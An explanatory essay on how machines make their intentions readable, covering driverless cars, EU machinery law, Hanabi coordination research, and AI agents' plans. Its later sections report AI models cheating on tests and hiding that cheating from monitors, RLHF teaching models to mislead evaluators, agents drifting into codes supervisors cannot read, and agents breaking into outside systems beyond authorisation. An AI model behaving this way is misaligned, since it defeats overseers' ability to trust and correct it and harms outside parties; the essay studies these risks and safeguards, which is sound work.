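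Once a pedestrian is in the road, stopping is also the best choice for the passengers, who gain 1 point if the car stops and lose 500 if it doesn't. They would do better if she believed that the car might not stop. But a designer could make that belief true only by sometimes letting the car hit people, which nobody would accept.

One reply to this argument is that a car can't always stop in time, even if it is programmed to yield. At 10 metres per second, a car that brakes very hard, at 7 metres per second squared, still needs about seven metres to stop, so someone who steps out five metres in front of it will be hit at roughly 20 km/h. A pedestrian can also mistake an ordinary car for a driverless one, or step out when the car's sensors have missed her. Any of these risks can bring p back below 99.9%.

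Pedestrians may also care about the people they delay. In the table, a pedestrian who steps out gains 1 point and the passengers lose 1, so she would wait only if their points mattered to her as much as her own. For a bus whose passengers would lose 20 points in total, she would wait if she valued their points at more than a twentieth of hers. Pedestrians may therefore be more willing to wait for a full bus than for a car with one person in it.

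The experiments give some support to both sides. Che and colleagues noticed that bolder participants realised sooner that the robot would slow down and were more likely to cut in front of it. More timid people kept their distance, so the robot sometimes did not need to slow down. But when the vibration signalled that the robot was going first, people passed in front of it only 11% of the time, although it would still have tried to avoid them. In the French experiment, people hesitated with driverless cars, starting later and taking longer to cross.

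None of these people were late for anything, so they had little to gain by pushing in, and they had little time to learn how much they could get away with. Che's program assumes that people will not deliberately get in the robot's way. The researchers consider this reasonable in homes, offices and hospitals, and they left hostile behaviour to later work. Millard-Ball's argument is about people who know from long experience that the cars will stop, so hesitant newcomers do not refute it. A proper test would observe pedestrians on streets where driverless cars have become ordinary.

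### What it will do, and how far it can be pushed

The exploitation argument is that people are tempted to step out when they know how a car would respond if they got in its way. A car that brakes early or lights up a display shows its intention in this encounter. It can make that intention completely clear without revealing how it would respond to someone in its way, so the argument doesn't count against readable machines. For example, a car that is driving on can show this, even though its program would stop it in an emergency.

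When a driverless car shows what it is about to do, both the car and the pedestrian benefit, because neither gains from a misunderstanding. Information about the car's limits is more useful to a pedestrian who wants to take advantage of the car. A designer might therefore want to keep those limits vague, but this will be difficult because thousands of cars may run the same program. Anyone who discovers that one of them always stops then knows that they all do, whereas testing one human driver reveals little about the next.

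Making the car look less likely to stop could also make it harder to read. If it crept forward to discourage people from crossing, a pedestrian it was going to let pass would see it both stopping and moving off. She might hesitate in the road or wait for a signal that never came. It seems better for the car's movement to show what it will do, and to deal with persistent obstruction in some other way, such as railings or traffic rules.

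### What European law requires

European Union law will soon require some machines to make their plans readable, though mainly to the people who operate them. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold or put into use in the EU. Annex III requires manufacturers, where relevant, to adapt certain machinery so that it communicates what it plans to do and why in a way operators can understand. The same point requires the machinery to respond to people appropriately, for instance through words, gestures or body movement.

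The duty covers machinery whose behaviour or logic is wholly or partly "self-evolving" and which can work at different levels of autonomy. A robot that follows fixed rules may therefore not be covered, even if people find it just as hard to read. The duty is one of several ergonomic principles for reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. It sets no standard for how quickly or accurately anyone must understand the machine, and manufacturers can choose between speech, text, lights and movement.

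The annex defines an operator as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. Someone walking past a delivery robot does none of these things. She may count as an "exposed person", meaning anyone wholly or partly in the danger zone, but the duty to communicate planned actions mentions only operators. Other requirements protect her. Manufacturers must consider people who share a space with a machine without working with it, both in preventing dangerous contact and in limiting psychological stress. If an operator can't check that the danger zone is empty and the machine can't be kept from starting while someone is there, the machine must give a warning signal before it starts.

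The regulation doesn't cover driverless cars, because it excludes motor vehicles that fall under the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules. The requirements in Annex III apply from 20 January 2027 to the machinery it covers.

The European Union has since amended both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation, with effect from 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide on an unofficial website, says the Commission will do this by amending Annex III, which also contains the duty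 to communicate planned actions.

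## Hanabi: teammates who read each other's moves

A delivery robot's intentions have to be clear to strangers, but regular partners can use signals that only they understand. Computer scientists study this difference with Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score and can tell each other very little.

In the two-player version, the deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card on the piles, up to 25. Each player holds five cards and can see her partner's hand but not her own. On her turn she plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, she names one colour or one number and points out every card in her partner's hand that matches it. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and the team gets a token back when someone discards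 a card or plays a 5. If a player plays a card out of order, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

### What "green" means

Suppose the green pile has only a 1 on it, so the team needs a green 2. A player sees that her partner holds one and tells him, "Your second card is green." If he takes this literally, the card could be any of nine: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and the 5 (assuming she holds no green cards and nobody has discarded any). The chance that he can play it is therefore only 2 in 9, or 22%.

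He can learn more by asking why she spent a token on the hint. If, for illustration, he thinks she would give this hint 80% of the time when the card was playable and 10% of the time when it was not, Bayes' rule raises the chance that it is playable to 70%. If the two have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, he can be certain. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) use a similar example in *Off-Belief Learning* to separate grounded information, which follows from the rules of the game, from what a convention adds.

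The convention saves a token and a turn, because without it she would also have to tell him that the card is a 2. But it is risky with a stranger. Someone who doesn't know the convention might say "green" to stop him from discarding the only green 5. If he then plays it, the team loses a life and can never finish the green pile.

Partners can also build new conventions on existing ones. Once a hint means "play this card", a player can hold that card back to signal that something else is more urgent.

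### Codes that only copies share

Programs usually learn Hanabi by self-play, in which one program controls both players and improves their strategies together. If a hint happens to precede a useful move early in training, both players can learn to treat it as a signal for that move, regardless of its literal meaning. Another training run starts from different random choices and can end up with different signals.

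Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how well these codes work between players trained separately. They trained 12 versions of a leading self-play program, SAD, using four network designs with three random starting points each. The versions averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with each other. In one pairing, a player named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

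Each program's copy could read its intentions perfectly. The other programs played by the same rules and had learned by the same method, but they could not work out its code before they lost the game.

### Other-play

To remove such codes, Hu and colleagues developed other-play, which they explain with a game about levers. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers, and both get 1 point if they choose the same one. If the levers are indistinguishable, they match one time in ten. But if a match on one of the levers earns only 0.9 points, both players do better by choosing that lever, because picking at random among the other nine earns them an average of 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is easy to agree on because it is unique, like the only house on Schelling's map.

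Self-play never chooses this lever, because a program that controls both hands can always match on a lever worth 1. Its objective is J(π₁, π₂), the expected score when the two players follow policies π₁ and π₂. Other-play changes this to

objective = average over all φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Each φ is a symmetry, a way of relabelling the game that leaves its rules and scores unchanged. Randomly relabelling the nine equal levers moves a partner's choice among them to a random one of the nine, but the 0.9 lever stays where it is.

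In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains. Before each training game, the program shuffles the colours separately for each player. Suppose blue has come to mean "play your first card" and red "discard it". After the shuffle, one player's blue may appear as red to the other, so the code stops earning points and training weakens it. Training keeps only the conventions that work however the partner has labelled the colours.

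Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses other-play, a second designer who builds a partner independently can do no better than to use it too. The proof assumes that neither designer can rely on the names of colours or actions.

Shuffling the colours doesn't prevent every secret code. The program can't shuffle the numbers, because a 1 has to come before a 2, so players can still agree on secret meanings for number hints. One version also learned to use every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are arranged.

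The researchers then asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play one game with an other-play program and one with a self-play program. The self-play program had also learned to predict which cards were playable, and this makes its play easier for others to follow.

| Program and year | With a copy | With a separately trained partner | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
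| SAD, self-play (2019) | 23.97 | 2.52 | Not tested |
| SAD with card prediction, self-play (2019) | 23.99 | 20.99 | 9.15 |
| SAD with card prediction and other-play (2020) | 24.06 | 22.07 | 15.75 |

Two different people played each shuffled deck, one with each program. The other-play team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on three and the same on two. It lost all its lives in 45% of games, compared with 85% for the self-play team.

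The program in the second row did well with partners that differed from it only in their random starting point, but scored less than half as much with people. Programs trained by the same method can share habits that people don't have, so testing them only with each other can overstate how well they work with people.

For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average score of 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website. The 15.75 is slightly high compared with other results because Hu and colleagues let teams keep their points after losing their last life, while many researchers score such a game as zero.

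Other-play also needs someone to supply the symmetries. This is easy for card colours, but finding symmetries in an unfamiliar task is computationally hard, as Cui, Hu and colleagues point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022). *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn them, including equivalences that go beyond relabelling.

### Off-belief learning

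A year after other-play, largely the same researchers proposed off-belief learning, which needs no list of symmetries. It starts with a policy π₀ that picks moves at random and trains a new policy, π₁, to maximise

value of a move = expected future score, if all past moves came from π₀ and all future moves come from π₁

A random player is no more likely to say "green" about a playable card than about any other green card. A player who treats the hint as if it came from a random player keeps his estimate at 22% and waits to hear that the card is a 2. But the method assumes sensible play from then on, so his partner still learns that telling him the number will be useful.

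Hu and colleagues train the program as follows:

1. A neural network studies games played by π₀ and learns to estimate what a player's hidden cards might be, given what that player has seen.
2. When the learning player considers a move, the program draws an imaginary hand from these estimates.
3. It tries the move in an imaginary game with that hand, and the partner replies using the current version of π₁.
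4. It uses the outcome to update the value of the move, while the real game continues separately.

The second step keeps private codes from working. A partner may have said "green" because of a secret rule about the first card, but the program redraws that card as if the hint had been random, so following the secret rule brings no reliable gain.

A smaller game shows how this differs from preparing for a random partner. The first player sees either a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that her partner sees the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point. The team then gains 10 points if her partner names the animal correctly, loses 10 if the partner names the wrong one, and gains 0.5 if the partner doesn't guess.

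If the partner treats the light as random, guessing scores 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5. Removing the wall scores 10 − 5 = 5, which is the best she can do without a code. Off-belief learning found this solution. Ten self-play programs all used the light, but some used it to mean "cat" and others "dog", so they scored 10 in about half their pairings and −10 in the rest. A program trained as the best reply to a random partner ended the game for 1 point, because that partner's moves didn't depend on what he saw.

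Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in how the program picks its moves, there is only one possible π₁. Separate training runs should therefore produce compatible players. The guarantee applies when players take turns. If both players pull a lever at the same time, there is no earlier move to reinterpret, and the method can settle on any lever, as self-play does.

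Repeating the process adds inference in controlled steps. Level 2 reads past moves as if they came from level 1, which tends to share useful facts. If a partner avoids a move that looks good, a level 2 player can infer that the partner has seen a reason to avoid it. The 2021 results include a partner trained to imitate people's recorded games:

| Program | With a copy | With a separately trained partner | With the imitation of people |
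|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

A pair that relies only on the literal content of hints can score almost 21. Reading more into each other's moves adds about three points, whether a player is paired with a copy of itself or with a program that imitates people. Even a partner that avoids private codes does better if it draws the ordinary inferences that people expect.

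Unlike people, the imitation can't work out a new partner's habits during a game. This may partly explain why other-play scored only 8.55 with it but 15.75 with the board game players, although the scoring also differed. Off-belief learning can't adapt to a partner during a game either. It interprets every past move as if a player at a fixed lower level had made it, so it ignores any convention the two players develop as they go.

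### Equal scores, different partners

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared the other-play program with SmartBot, which follows rules written by a person. Twenty-nine people played three games with each, in varying order, without knowing which was which. The researchers expected other-play to score higher and be more popular, since its designers had built it for unfamiliar partners. Hu and colleagues had not asked people what they thought of it.

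Scores did not differ significantly between the two partners (p = .709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure, including trust and whether they understood their partner's intentions. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found the learned partner unpredictable and unreliable, and disliked playing with it even when the team scored well.

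Most participants rated themselves as fairly experienced, so they may have preferred SmartBot because they already knew the common human conventions it uses. Siu and colleagues found that experienced players scored higher with SmartBot, but the link between experience and score was not significant for other-play. The two correlations were close (0.25 and 0.19), so this is only weak evidence that experience helped more with SmartBot. Scores also rose from the first set of games to the second, which suggests that people adapted as they played.

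A game score may not show how hard a person worked to get it. If she compensates for a confusing partner by thinking harder, the team may lose no points, but she has good reason to want a different partner. A program trained only on the score isn't rewarded for sparing her that effort.

A larger study, with 241 participants, supports measuring more than the score. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports that the team's final score predicted people's preferences less well than how varied the program's actions were or how well it worked with other programs. The partners tested included SmartBot, three levels of off-belief learning and a program that moved at random.

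Researchers still use Hanabi to study how people judge artificial partners. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played two rounds each with another person, a rule-based program and a program that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. The purpose was to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems, not to find the highest-scoring team.

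### Language models and "natural" rules

Language models might seem better suited to playing with strangers, because they have learned from text how people communicate. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with nine simple coordination problems, including the cat-and-dog game. They told each model that it would face an independently developed partner.

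When different models played together, they scored well below the 5 points they could have secured by removing the wall. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any meaning it gave the light was arbitrary, but used it anyway to avoid losing points by removing the wall. It switched the light on for a cat, reasoning that "on" usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 reasoned that the natural meaning of "on" was "dog" and guessed wrong.

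When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical model, it became more confident but not more consistent. It removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and always switched on the light, whichever animal it saw. Knowing that the partner was a copy should have helped, since both players would presumably find the same rule natural.

The same problem appeared in a smaller version of Hanabi. Many failures occurred because the model receiving a hint assumed that every hinted card would eventually be playable, but the partner giving the hint wasn't following that rule. Human players use this rule and call it the Good Touch Principle.

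The models did well when words and actions had a meaningful connection. In a game where players could match hints to cards by ordinary reasoning, models that chose each move from a written description did about as well as people and used the same strategies. Models that wrote a complete program in advance did poorly because they fell back on arbitrary rules such as alphabetical order. That order can change with the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Katze* comes after *Hund* in German.

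Hayler and colleagues propose that developers give their agents a shared instruction to avoid any signal that could equally mean something else. With this instruction, the models consistently removed the wall in the cat-and-dog game. It reduced failures in six of the nine problems for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But it also made agents too cautious in games where they could have worked out a convention together, as off-belief learning does.

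More capable models are not reliably better at this. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than the older GPT-5.2. These tests paired models with each other, so they don't show how well any of them would play Hanabi with a person.

### Clear to a partner, opaque to everyone else

The Hanabi codes are a reason to doubt that cooperation produces readable behaviour. Partners gain by being clear to each other, and a private code can achieve this more efficiently than a signal anyone could read. If rivals are watching, secrecy is a further advantage.

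Clear movement avoids this problem when its meaning comes from the task. In the experiments by Faria and colleagues, leaders kept away from the food they didn't want, and a follower could interpret this without learning a code. The researchers found no case in which these detours measurably slowed the team. Even on the largest grid of the hunting game, where the signals no longer helped the follower identify the next prey, teams took about 315 steps with either a clear leader or an efficient one.

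The followers in these simulations inferred the target by Bayes' rule, much as the leader's training assumed, so a different watcher might read the same detours less well. But a supervisor who knows the possible targets can at least reason from them, whereas someone who knows only the rules of Hanabi can't tell that "blue" means "discard your first card".

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government dated 10 August, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar problem among AI agents working across organisations. Agents that interact repeatedly may drift from ordinary language towards shorter formats that people can't follow without special tools. They need not be trying to evade supervision, since a format can spread simply because it works. The researchers call this legibility collapse and note that nobody has the authority to prevent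 it on the open internet.

They present this as a risk and don't measure how often it happens. The Hanabi experiments show that the mechanism is plausible, because SAD developed codes that other programs couldn't read even though nobody rewarded it for secrecy. Hu and colleagues partly deciphered their programs' conventions by recording how each player responded to every kind of hint over 1,000 games, but a supervisor who has to decide now whether to stop an agent may not have time for that.

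Reid and colleagues suggest safeguards for agents within one organisation, including paraphrasing each message before passing it on. This resembles other-play's shuffling of colours, because it disrupts codes that depend on exact wording but keeps the ordinary meaning. It blocks many hidden signals but not all, just as some Hanabi codes survive the shuffling.

An organisation can also require agents to attach a readable explanation to messages in their own shorthand. But the explanation may not match the reasoning behind the message, and the receiving agent can ignore it and act on the shorthand. A supervisor is safer if the agents have to act on the readable version themselves, because any error or omission in it will affect their work. This may make them less efficient. In Hanabi, pairs that used only the literal meaning of hints scored about 13% less than the best agents paired with copies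 of themselves, though the loss could be larger or smaller in other kinds of work.

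## AI agents that plan and work with people in software

When an AI agent works for a person, it can explain what it is about to do in ordinary language, so nobody has to learn a code. An agent of this kind is a language model that chooses an action, such as clicking a link or running some code, looks at the result, and chooses again until the task seems finished. The person knows what she wants and the agent has a way of getting it, so each has something to learn from the other. The agent can show its intention in five ways:

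- a plan before it starts
- a question when the request could mean several things
- a notice before a step that nobody can undo
- a running account of its work
- its chain of thought, the text the model writes while reasoning, before its answer or action

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) divides what an agent can reveal into its current state, its reasons and its projected actions. If an agent is fixing an online shop's refund feature, "I'm running the tests" reveals its current state, "The formula adds refunds to the bill, so I'm correcting it" gives a reason, and "Next, I'll recalculate last month's bills" projects an action. A plan mostly lists projected actions, a running account mostly describes the current state, a chain of thought should contain reasons, and a question shows what the agent doesn't know.

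Li and colleagues recommend that agents give reasons and projected actions during planning, or when the user doesn't know the task well. During execution they prefer brief reports on the current state, because too much detail can overwhelm people. They base this advice on earlier research and did not test it in an experiment. They also suggest holding back projected actions until the user has attention to spare. That works for a change of route, but the user has to know about a deletion beforehand, however busy she is.

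*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes matching the safeguard to the possible harm. Low-risk browsing may need only a log and a check afterwards, while a large payment or a deletion should generally need a preview or explicit approval. The agent should also favour steps that people can reverse, such as drafting a message instead of sending it.

### Editing the plan together

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a system from Microsoft that puts most of these ideas into practice. It works as follows:

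1. If the request is unclear, the system asks a question.
2. It writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps or ask for changes, and nothing happens until she accepts the plan.
3. A coordinating agent gives each step to a specialist, such as one that operates a browser or one that writes code. The user can watch, interrupt or take over the browser.
4. If the plan stops working, the coordinator writes a new one and asks her to approve it.
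5. Before every action, the system checks whether anyone could undo it.

For the last check, the developers labelled each type of action in advance as always, never or possibly irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the system asks for approval first. It scrolls without asking, because scrolling is never irreversible. A click is possibly irreversible, so a second language model looks at the particular case and decides whether to ask.

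An editable plan lets people add knowledge they didn't think to put in the request. A user who asks for a laptop charger may see that the agent plans to search Amazon, and tell it that only the manufacturer sells the official one. Her request was clear, but she had no reason to mention where to buy the charger until she saw the plan.

Mozannar and colleagues estimated how much a person's help benefits an agent by having a language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants that often requires web searches, files or code. The simulated user commented on plans, and the agent could ask it for help when stuck.

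| | Questions answered correctly | Questions on which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | – |
| With a simulated user running a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With a simulated user who had a person's written solution | 51.9% | 10% |

A little help raised the score a lot, but this doesn't show that people understood the agent better, because most of the useful information went from the user to the agent. The simulated user also supplied the final answer whenever the agent failed to give one. This happened on 18% of the questions in the bottom row, so it could account for much of the 21.6-point gain. Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in at any time. But the simulated user had a worked solution, which few real users who need an agent would have.

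Twelve people then used the system to do three tasks at the same time: order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and compare ticket prices for an aquarium. Many edited the plans, usually to add their own preferences. Several wanted the agent to ask more questions when a task was vague, and two preferred to get the questions all at once. The agent sometimes ignored people's changes to the plan, and one participant complained that it "had a set idea of what it wanted to do".

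The plans also left out decisions that affected the result. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed the user lived outside Washington State, although residency changes the price. Another participant noticed the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." On three of the four benchmarks tested, a typical plan had only two steps, so a user who approves one leaves nearly all the detailed choices to the agent.

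### Plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell a good plan from a bad one. The researchers gave 248 people six everyday tasks and an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The assistant wrote a plan, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment. The researchers chose three tasks where its plan was correct and three where it was flawed. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct each action, some could do both, and 63 could do neither.

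After seeing each plan, people said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. These are the results for the 63 people who could not intervene:

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
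| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the correct ones, so trust barely depended on whether the plan was right. The currency plan shows why the flaws were hard to spot. The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, and the plan mentioned both. But it put them in the same step, and the assistant performed only one action per step, so it left one out. A tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan looked complete to a reader who had forgotten it.

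The study probably overstates how wrong people were. It counts trust in any flawed plan as a mistake, although the assistant still paid the credit card bill correctly 78% of the time. It also counts trust in the Japan plan as justified, although the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even a careful reader could not have predicted the results well from these plans, since across all groups the assistant got a third of its results wrong when it had a top-rated plan.

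Letting people edit the plans raised the success rate on the currency task only from zero to between 10% and 13%. On average, editing made correct plans worse. Success on the alarm task was 75% to 82% when people could edit the plan and 89% to 95% when they could not. Correcting individual actions worked better for the trip to Japan, raising success from about 5% to more than 20%, because people could reject an unsuitable itinerary when it appeared. Neither editing plans nor correcting actions made people's trust more accurate, and both made the work more demanding.

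Newer models than GPT-3.5-turbo make fewer mistakes of this sort, but people still seem to trust a tidy plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who check an agent's plan instead of its code because they assume the agent will follow the plan. Some spend a long time drafting detailed specifications with the agent for this reason. Others check test results instead of the code, and how safe that is depends on how good the tests are.

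### How much people can review

Developers take these shortcuts because reading everything an agent produces can use up much of the time the agent saves. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, *Hedwig* (2026) found that most wanted fewer interruptions. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Yet 13 worried about subtle bugs passing review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code.

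People can still miss an agent's errors when it gives a fuller running account of its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer. The usual display was a long list of steps with summaries in between, and participants using it missed small errors that greatly affected the result. A complete account may make such errors harder to find, because the decisive step takes up no more space than a routine click.

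*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examines where reviewing fails. Its participants worked with a coding agent on tasks that included silent defects, errors that produce no warning. In one task, the refund calculation was wrong. Testing a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero. But a participant who ran this test still had to notice the wrong balance, correct the calculation and check the correction. Some participants saw evidence of a defect and still did not fix it.

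Losses compound across these four stages. If a reviewer had an 80% chance of success at each one, she would fix only 41% of the defects (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), although she would seem careful at every stage. The participants checked more effectively in the second round, which suggests that practice may help.

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that agents should make their work easier to check by producing material suited to the task and the user. An agent that cleans a dataset might include a short note on how it handled missing values, because that choice can change the result without causing an error message. The paper leaves open how much communication people can handle before their judgement suffers.

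An agent should ask for approval only when asking is likely to save more time than it takes. Suppose correcting a wrong payment takes an hour and reading a request takes a minute. If the user catches every mistake, the agent should ask whenever more than one payment in 60 would be wrong. If she overlooks half the mistakes, it should ask only when more than one in 30 would be wrong. Frequent requests can therefore defeat their purpose if they lead her to click "approve" without reading. In the Magentic-UI study, half of the 12 participants thought it unnecessary to approve adding something to a shopping basket, but several wanted to approve payments.

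An agent can decide whether to ask a clarifying question much as Che and colleagues' robot decided whether to send a message, by weighing the interruption against the likely harm from a misunderstanding. This works only if the agent's confidence is accurate, because an agent that has overlooked a second meaning of a request won't ask about it.

Showing a plan also has little value if the agent can't change course when the user objects. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests this with agents that browse the web. The researchers first let an agent finish a task and count its actions. They then replay the task and, after a set proportion of those actions, insert a message from a simulated user changing the request, which the agent has to follow from there. Using a proportion makes interruptions comparable between short and long tasks. A halfway interruption, for example, comes after 5 actions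 in a ten-action task and after 20 in a forty-action one. Because the researchers fix the moment in advance, the test can't show whether a person would have noticed in time that she needed to interrupt.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

A robot arm that swings to the right has already started the movement that people see it making. An agent can write a plan with almost no effort and then do something else, so its plan is more like an easily sent message than a movement. This can happen without any intent to deceive. In the trip to Japan, the agent made a wrong choice after writing a correct plan.

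Users can compare an agent's plan with what it did, but its reasons are harder to check because nobody sees them directly. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested the reasons models give by asking them multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so an honest account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

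Both models are now old, and the test may be unusually unfavorable because a model can adopt a hinted answer without working anything out in writing. An agent with a long and difficult task may have to write down the steps that lead to its actions. The results show that a sensible explanation can leave out the decisive influence, but not that reasoning text is useless.

Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, studied a model that was learning to program and sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model caught much more of this cheating when it could read the first model's chain of thought than when it saw only the actions. But later models may not be as readable. In September 2026, OpenAI said the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

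### Rewarding text that sounds right

Rewarding models for clear explanations can encourage misleading ones, because a reader who doesn't know the truth can reward only what seems clear and correct. Suppose an agent fails to repair a program. If it admits this, the reader approves its report 20% of the time. If it writes a convincing account of a repair that doesn't work, she approves it 60% of the time, because she notices the problem in only 40% of cases. Training on her approval will then favour the convincing account, even though nobody intended to reward deception.

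Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people approve of, made models more convincing but no better at answering questions about a long text or solving programming problems. After the training, people with limited time accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programming problems.

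Penalising bad reasoning can go wrong in the same way. When the OpenAI researchers penalised their model for thoughts that revealed cheating, it eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it, and much of the cheating continued. Developers who want to use the chain of thought as a warning therefore have a reason not to train the model to make its reasoning look good.

Earlier experiments tested robots and simulated leaders more strictly. A follower who misread a leader's movement walked towards the wrong food, and the team lost time. An agent has no similar penalty for a misleading explanation if the agent's reward depends on the reader's impression rather than on whether the reader can predict what the agent will do.

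### Checking actions against the plan

A log of the agent's actions provides evidence that doesn't depend on its explanation, provided that the agent can't edit the log. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a way of using such evidence with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It adds three reviews:

- whether the request or plan leaves open a choice that could substantially affect the work
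- whether a change to the planned approach needs further testing, disclosure or the user's approval
- whether the evidence supports the agent's conclusions

The researchers tried this on five research tasks adapted from documented problems. Codex did not disclose the key issues to the user without the reviews, but identified and disclosed them in all five tasks with the reviews. The researchers picked tasks that fit the three reviews, so the result shows that the method can work but not how often it would help in ordinary use.

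The reviews address a weakness in simply comparing an agent's actions with its plan. An agent can follow a two-step plan exactly and still make a bad choice that wasn't in the plan, as in the aquarium task. It can also have a good reason to depart from the plan, such as a website being down. It is more useful to ask whether the user would have wanted to know about the choice or the change. Codex carries out the reviews itself, so it may overlook the same things again. A separate reviewer with access to the log would be a stronger check.

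Checking an agent's actions afterwards also comes too late when nobody can undo them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests, going beyond what the companies had authorised. The organisations had no chance to refuse, and both companies later paused some of their work while they improved their safeguards. Advance notice of dangerous steps, such as these break-ins, protects people only when something outside the agent blocks the action until they reply.

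### Strategies that others can read

So far the agent has worked for the person who reads its plan. Agents that represent different people may have partly conflicting interests, and then each has to decide how to treat the other. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, studies what happens when they can read each other's strategies. The rules are:

1. Each player's strategy is a short document in ordinary language.
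2. In each round, one player is the dictator and may either share 60 units equally with the other player or take them all.
3. A language model reads both documents and applies the dictator's strategy, which may depend on what the recipient's document says.
4. Every strategy plays as dictator and as recipient against every strategy, including itself.

The value of v units is ln(1 + v), the natural logarithm, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Thirty units are worth 3.43 points and 60 are worth 4.11. A dictator who shares gives up 0.68 points, and the recipient gains 3.43, about five times as much. The situation is mixed-motive because the dictator does better by taking in any single round, but two players who share with each other both do better than two who take.

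Glass entered nine strategies and used Claude Opus 4.6 to make the 81 decisions. Six of them show the main pattern:

| Strategy | When it shares | Times it shared (of 9) | Times others or its copy shared with it (of 9) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | With cooperative strategies, unless they are too generous | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
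| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with a player who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
| Anti-exploiter | With strategies that seem cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Generous | Always | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

Selfish came last because the others could read its document, and only Generous shared with it. Generous did badly because some strategies took from it, either for giving without conditions or for supporting Selfish. The most successful strategies shared only with some players and made their condition clear enough for the language model to recognise.

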